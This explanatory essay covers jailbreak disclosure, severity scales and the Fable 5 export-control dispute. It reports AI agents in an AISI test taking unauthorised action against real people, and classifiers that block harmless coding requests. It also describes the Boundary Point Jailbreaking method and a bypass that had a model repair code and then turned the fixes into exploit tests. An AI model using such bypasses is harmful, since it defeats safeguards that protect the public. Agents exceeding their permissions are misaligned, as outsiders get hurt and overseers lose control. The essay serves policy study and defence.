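Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that Longpre said at the time the plan had to become "common and accepted practice". Since then, the reporting tools have improved more than legal protection has. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it alone decides who qualifies. The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether the promise covers someone who reports one by email. Anthropic also doesn't promise to keep a tester's account open.

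Owners would find that last promise hard to make, because a researcher's prompts may look just like an attacker's. Exempting anyone who claimed to be doing research would weaken account bans. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic partly solves this problem by requiring researchers to create their test accounts with a special HackerOne email address and label their requests with their user name. An owner could do the same for registered jailbreak testers, though this wouldn't protect someone who discovers a jailbreak by accident.

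### Should researchers publish attacks?

The usual view in software security is that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm, because defenders learn what to fix. Anthropic endorses this view in its July 2026 post on cyber safeguards and quotes the US government in support. Anthropic adds that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a public report or the fix.

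Publication can also push a slow owner to act, and other researchers need to see attacks to test their defences. The repeated failures of defences against adversarial examples became known because researchers published both the defences and the attacks that beat them. Buyers and policymakers benefit too, because they would otherwise have to rely on what owners choose to reveal.

The danger is that a working jailbreak is much easier to reuse than most research, because a person can copy a prompt without understanding it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The reports show that dangerous people want such techniques, but not that they got them from researchers.

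Earlier tests partly support both sides. Published attacks on image generators almost never worked when Kharlapenko and colleagues tried them on OpenAI's models, which suggests that owners can use public work to improve their safeguards. But FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by combining techniques that were mostly public already, so publication helps the defence only if the owner responds to it.

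The risk of publishing a weakness depends largely on who can install a fix. If the owner hosts the model on its own computers, publishing after the fix carries fairly little risk. A published jailbreak may work for years on downloaded copies that never receive the fix, but it helps attackers less there because they can already remove the refusal training.

Researchers can reduce the danger by publishing what they found without the prompts or code needed to repeat it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes public techniques from public prompts. It describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that UK AISI announced in February 2026. The program adds random noise to harmful requests until a few get past the safeguards, and uses the share that get through as a score. It then improves the attack text while gradually removing the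 noise. Owners can learn from this description to look for long series of similar, garbled requests, but an attacker would still have to build the program and pay for the queries.

According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan AI also releases every result from its 17 benchmarks but keeps the test items private. It says it does this to keep them out of the data owners use to train new models, since a model that had seen the test could score well without being safer. Keeping the items private also prevents most attackers from copying the attacks.

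Withholding the attack prompts makes a result harder to check. An outsider can't tell whether the attack worked as described or whether the judge counted nonsense replies as successes. Researchers can partly solve this by giving the full material to the model's owner and to a government institute or another trusted team, which can repeat the test.

### Two scales for severity

Software companies commonly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Until 2026, AI companies had no comparable shared scale for jailbreaks. One owner might treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another considered it minor, and a government had no agreed way to judge between them.

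In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Both scales score a jailbreak on four axes. The descriptions of the Forum's scores come from Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

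| Question | Anthropic's name | Forum's name | Forum's score of 0 | Forum's score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
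| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can run an automated attack |
| How easily can someone find it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Only with great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Under Anthropic's draft, the assessor adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. The assessor may raise the calculated level, for example if the owner has no way to fix the jailbreak soon, but may not lower it.

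That discretion is necessary because adding the scores can hide an extreme one. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, yet the first might give an expert a powerful new weapon. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds a critical, hard-to-discover flaw in widely used software. That single output could justify a higher severity level even if the jailbreak rarely works.

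Discoverability also makes the rating depend on the person who reports the jailbreak. A jailbreak scores 0 on that axis if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and gets the full score if somebody posts it online. This is a sensible measure of the immediate risk, but if an owner based bounties on the final level, researchers who kept quiet could earn less for the same discovery.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

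Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, was a critical flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs used to record events. Anthropic imagines two cases, set at different times, in which someone jailbreaks a model to find this flaw.

The example assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021. The jailbreak would then have had a high capability gain, because it would have given an attacker something new and very dangerous. Today the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it. If a jailbroken model finds it now, just as it would have then, the attacker gains nothing new, so the capability gain is zero. The rating is therefore CJS-0 regardless of the other axes, even if the jailbreak works on the first try and anyone can look it up.

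The Forum's baseline changes in the same way. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to help an attacker knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain unless it makes a better attack possible. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

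Rating jailbreaks against what attackers can already do helps owners concentrate on the ones that add to the danger. But that baseline changes over time, so a rating needs a date, and two assessors can disagree about what the baseline is. A jailbreak's rating would also fall if another company released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though an attacker could do just as much damage with the jailbreak as before.

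### Who does the rating, and what it leaves out

Both scales come from the companies whose models they rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that owners have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise models that withstood outside testing. The rule against lowering a CJS level helps only a little, because the owner can still choose low scores at the start.

The Fable 5 case shows the conflict of interest. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models, including its Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the reported behaviour. On Anthropic's scale, the jailbreak would therefore provide little or no capability gain. Anthropic may well be right about the jailbreak, but it proposed the scale after the dispute, and the baseline came from its own tests.

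Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing a broader score for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. CNAS wants US government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. One of its four rating axes is "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one message, a conversation or a long task that an agent carries out. Neither company scale has a separate axis for this, although a jailbreak that survives a long task is much more useful for a cyberattack than one that produces a single answer.

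Both scales also cover only cyber jailbreaks. Those are easier to rate than biological ones, because a tester can run a piece of attack code on an isolated computer, but can't safely try out instructions for a pathogen. The bounty programme 0DIN has a scale that does cover other subjects, including illicit drugs and chemical and biological threats, as Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, explains. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

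score = 10 · (0.25·V + 0.15·M + 0.3·S + 0.3·F),

where V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models, S the share of subjects on which the jailbreak works, and F how fully the model gives the forbidden content. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and averages 80% for content scores 6.95. If it affected all five companies, the score would rise by a full point. Nothing in the formula depends on whether an attacker could get the same content elsewhere, so the baseline doesn't move, but instructions from an ordinary library book could score highly.

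Software companies have also learned that severity alone is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber notes that a CVSS score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. CISA no longer bases US government agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws on CVSS scores. The four jailbreak scales have similar gaps. Their scores don't depend on where the model is running, even though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. They also don't record whether attackers are already using the technique, which the owner of a hosted model could often find out by searching its own logs.

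## How do regulators and users learn of weaknesses, and what do they do then?

In June 2026 the US government had to decide how serious a reported jailbreak was, when the AI industry did not yet have a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. The government and Anthropic both talked to the press throughout, so the order of events is fairly clear, but most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic.

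### Testing before release

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers sent questions about cybersecurity, and most questions about biology and chemistry, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given the public access to abilities that the company had held back.

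Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. In its earlier launch announcement, the company said that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short first test, and that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

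Soon after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It argued that Pliny had got past the model's refusals but not the separate classifiers, which guard against the most dangerous misuse.

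The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a "jailbreak". Getting past a model's refusals defeats one layer of its safeguards, but Anthropic counts a jailbreak as real only if it also gives meaningful help with something highly dangerous. Outsiders could see Pliny's screenshots, but only Anthropic had the records showing which model wrote each answer.

### What Amazon's researchers did

The jailbreak that alarmed the government came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic privately gave the researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and has helped write international standards for disclosing software flaws. She describes the experiment in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

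The researchers took open-source programs with publicly known flaws and wrote other programs with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when they then asked it to. In several more manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

Asking a model to repair code can produce much of what asking it to attack the code would. Suppose a program sets aside room for a 20-letter name but never checks the length. To fix this, a model has to find the mistake, and the fix shows where it was. A good test enters a 21-letter name and checks that the program now rejects it. On a copy without the fix, the same test might crash the program, and an attacker could try to use that crash to take control.

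Moussouris calls this ordinary defensive work and denies that it bypassed the guardrails. In its first statement, Anthropic likewise described only a few minor flaws that were already known. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail more favourable to the government.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the findings. The agency replied that it believed an attacker could remove Fable 5's guardrails, as *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude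 Fable 5* (2026) reports.

Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. Officials told reporters that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

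Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

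*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no US government had previously used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide use. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the law fits such a model badly because it regulates goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas a hosted model stays on computers in the United States and only its answers go abroad.

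### The government's case

The officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as threats to national security, because none was as capable as Mythos. If the bypass gave access to that model's full abilities, an attacker could use it on more important software, even though Amazon's researchers had tried it only on minor flaws.

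They also objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. The company replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. A source close to Anthropic made a weaker claim to Axios, that the company had notified the government several times and nobody had objected.

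Officials did not publish their technical case, so its strength is hard to judge. The National Security Agency's opinion became public through unnamed sources. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the order to fears that China could gain access to the model. Nolan relays Semafor's more serious report, also from unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with the company.

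Some critics suspected another motive for the order. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real reason for the order, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the dispute.

### Could weaker models do the same?

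Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass had given nobody anything new. The company repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models, and many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight of the other models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit.

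If these results are right, the report was poor evidence of a new danger, because an attacker could have used one of the other models without bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial reason to want this result.

The tests also don't show whether the same bypass would let Fable 5 find flaws that the weaker models miss, which was part of the government's concern. Known and planted flaws are fairly easy to find, so a weak model and a strong one may both find all of them. A tester would have to try the bypass on difficult code whose flaws nobody had yet published, and neither Anthropic's account nor Moussouris's describes such a test. Anthropic states that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but that may be true of the cases in the report and not of harder ones.

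### What independent researchers objected to

Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she wanted them to have the best tools. She added that export controls don't cover foreign models or open ones, some of which she expected to match Mythos within months.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Over 40 people had signed it by the Sunday after the shutdown (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), and nearly 150 had signed two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). SC Media reports that the signatories described models of this class as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Stamos feared that American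 companies would stop building models that can do defensive research.

The number of experienced signatories is good evidence that defenders rely on this kind of help. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because Moussouris, who received the report from Anthropic, believed when she wrote about it that she was the only outside expert who had read it. Her description of the method is specific enough to be useful, but other experts could not check it against the report.

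Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government. Officials learned of this bypass because Amazon chose to tell them. A company that expects a modest finding to lead to a shutdown may not report the next one. But if the government never acts on serious reports, owners may dismiss them.

### How the models came back

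On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of government-approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. This version, which had fewer safeguards, therefore returned before the public one.

Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable 5. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, although Anthropic does not give a figure. Moussouris had predicted roughly this trade-off between blocking the behaviour and keeping the model useful to programmers.

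Anthropic also writes that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the emergency order. But the public knows of CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, and the company does not attribute the 99% figure to CAISI in its post.

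The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners at first. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

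Anthropic loosened the rules again in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that the new version may look for software flaws but not develop exploits for them. Users of Anthropic's programming tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards per session. Part of that reduction comes from allowing a task that the old classifiers blocked, so the figure does not measure how much more accurate the new ones are. The change came less than three months after the shutdown and gave users much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get.

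### What AI laws require

Lutnick had to use a law that was not written for AI models. The European Union and some American states have passed laws requiring the owners of the largest models to test them and report certain failures.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The owner must test the model adversarially, document the tests, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents without undue delay. A 2025 code of practice gives more detailed instructions. Companies that sign it promise, for example, to send a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it obeys the law.

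Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. The attacks it lists include adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The EU has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

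California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

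| Law | What the public can see | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Summaries of a signatory's safety framework and model reports, where the code of practice calls for them | Full model reports and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Usually nothing directly, though businesses that use a system must receive its tested level of robustness | Technical documentation for the authorities |
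| California, SB 53 | The developer's safety framework, a report on each new model, and yearly anonymised summaries of incidents from 2027 | Individual incident reports, and any details the developer removes to protect security or trade secrets |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents and other information from the owners of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and impose fines. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, so a customer may never learn what the Commission asked or what a company answered.

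These laws would probably not have required anyone to report Amazon's finding. The EU defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. California's definition also depends mostly on actual harm, although it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that researchers find before anybody misuses it falls outside both definitions, even though that is the best time for a regulator to learn of it. The Commission could ask about such a jailbreak, but it would first need a reason to suspect one existed.

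### What government testers learn and publish

Government testers can learn of weaknesses before anyone is harmed. UK AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements. It gives the companies the details they need to fix their safeguards and publishes more general results, such as its trends report. In its summary of that report, the UK government notes that protection varied between companies, but buyers also need to know which companies did badly.

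The institute has also reported a failure of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of cyber abilities. Some of the AI agents in the test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to measure what they could do. Testing a model's most dangerous abilities can therefore put outsiders at risk, so they have an interest in how the testers work as well as in what the tests find.

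CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, tests American companies' models before release, by agreement with the companies. After Fable 5 passed its test, the public learned CAISI's opinion of the model's safeguards from the company that made it. CAISI has been more open about foreign models. In September 2025 it reported publicly that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

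After the Fable 5 dispute, the government will receive more information privately. Anthropic promised its government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It also offered them computing power for their own tests. These commitments don't require either side to publish the results.

Anthropic will also take part in a clearinghouse for software flaws, which President Trump mandated in an executive order on 2 June. The White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July. Luta Security describes Gold Eagle's job as coordinating scans for flaws, confirming the findings and deciding what to fix first in open-source software and critical infrastructure. This description suggests that Gold Eagle deals with flaws in ordinary software, which AI models are now finding in large numbers,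 rather than jailbreaks of the models themselves.

### What users can find out

System cards contain the most detail, but they are long (Fable 5's has 319 pages) and written by the company selling the model. Readers also have to notice when the company's claims change. In June, Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, it reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, after tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by Gray Swan. The second claim doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, so a reader can't tell from the two claims whether the safeguards have improved.

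Public leaderboards make it easier to compare companies, because the same testers attack each model in the same way. In FAR.AI's ranking, two models were easily broken and two resisted every attack tried. But the ranking left out attackers who adapt, so a high rank does not guarantee that a model is secure.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades on subjects such as governance, current harms and planning for more powerful systems. The grades may help someone decide how far to trust a company, but a hospital that wants to know whether an assistant will leak patient records needs test results for that assistant.

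Software advisories are the easiest to act on. The 2019 notice about Cylance listed the affected versions, so customers could check their computers and update them. Users of a hosted model can rarely do anything similar. The owner installs a new classifier on its own computers, and customers may notice only that the model now refuses different requests. Anthropic tells users when it blocks a request to Fable 5 and passes it to another model, but users can't learn from that message how many attacks still get through.

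In June, many of Fable 5's users learned of the dispute when the model stopped working. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. For them, suddenly losing access was probably a more immediate problem than the jailbreak. Customers can't learn of that risk from a system card, because it depends on what a government may do.

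### Has publication changed anything?

Published findings have changed products. Cylance, for example, sent its customers a fix within days of learning of Skylight's bypass. Public complaints can also lead to changes. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1 looser safeguards partly in response to feedback from customers, many of whom had complained that the earlier ones blocked too much.

With Fable 5, by contrast, Amazon's researchers gave their report to officials privately, the government shut the model down, and Anthropic then retrained the classifier. The case shows that a private report can change a product quickly when a regulator acts on it, but it doesn't show whether publishing the report would have worked as well.

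It is less clear whether the public criticism changed the government's mind. The Next Web reports that several news outlets saw the lifting of the controls as a response to industry objections and fear of foreign competition, but officials did not give that explanation. The new classifier and Anthropic's promises also came before the decision, and any of these could have been enough to prompt it. The dispute did lead Anthropic to begin work on a shared severity scale.

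There is much less evidence that security findings affect what people buy. The shutdown revived calls in Europe for AI that foreign governments can't switch off, and the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called it a "wake-up call". If European buyers change suppliers as a result, they will do so because they fear losing access to American models, not because they have compared how well the models resist attack.
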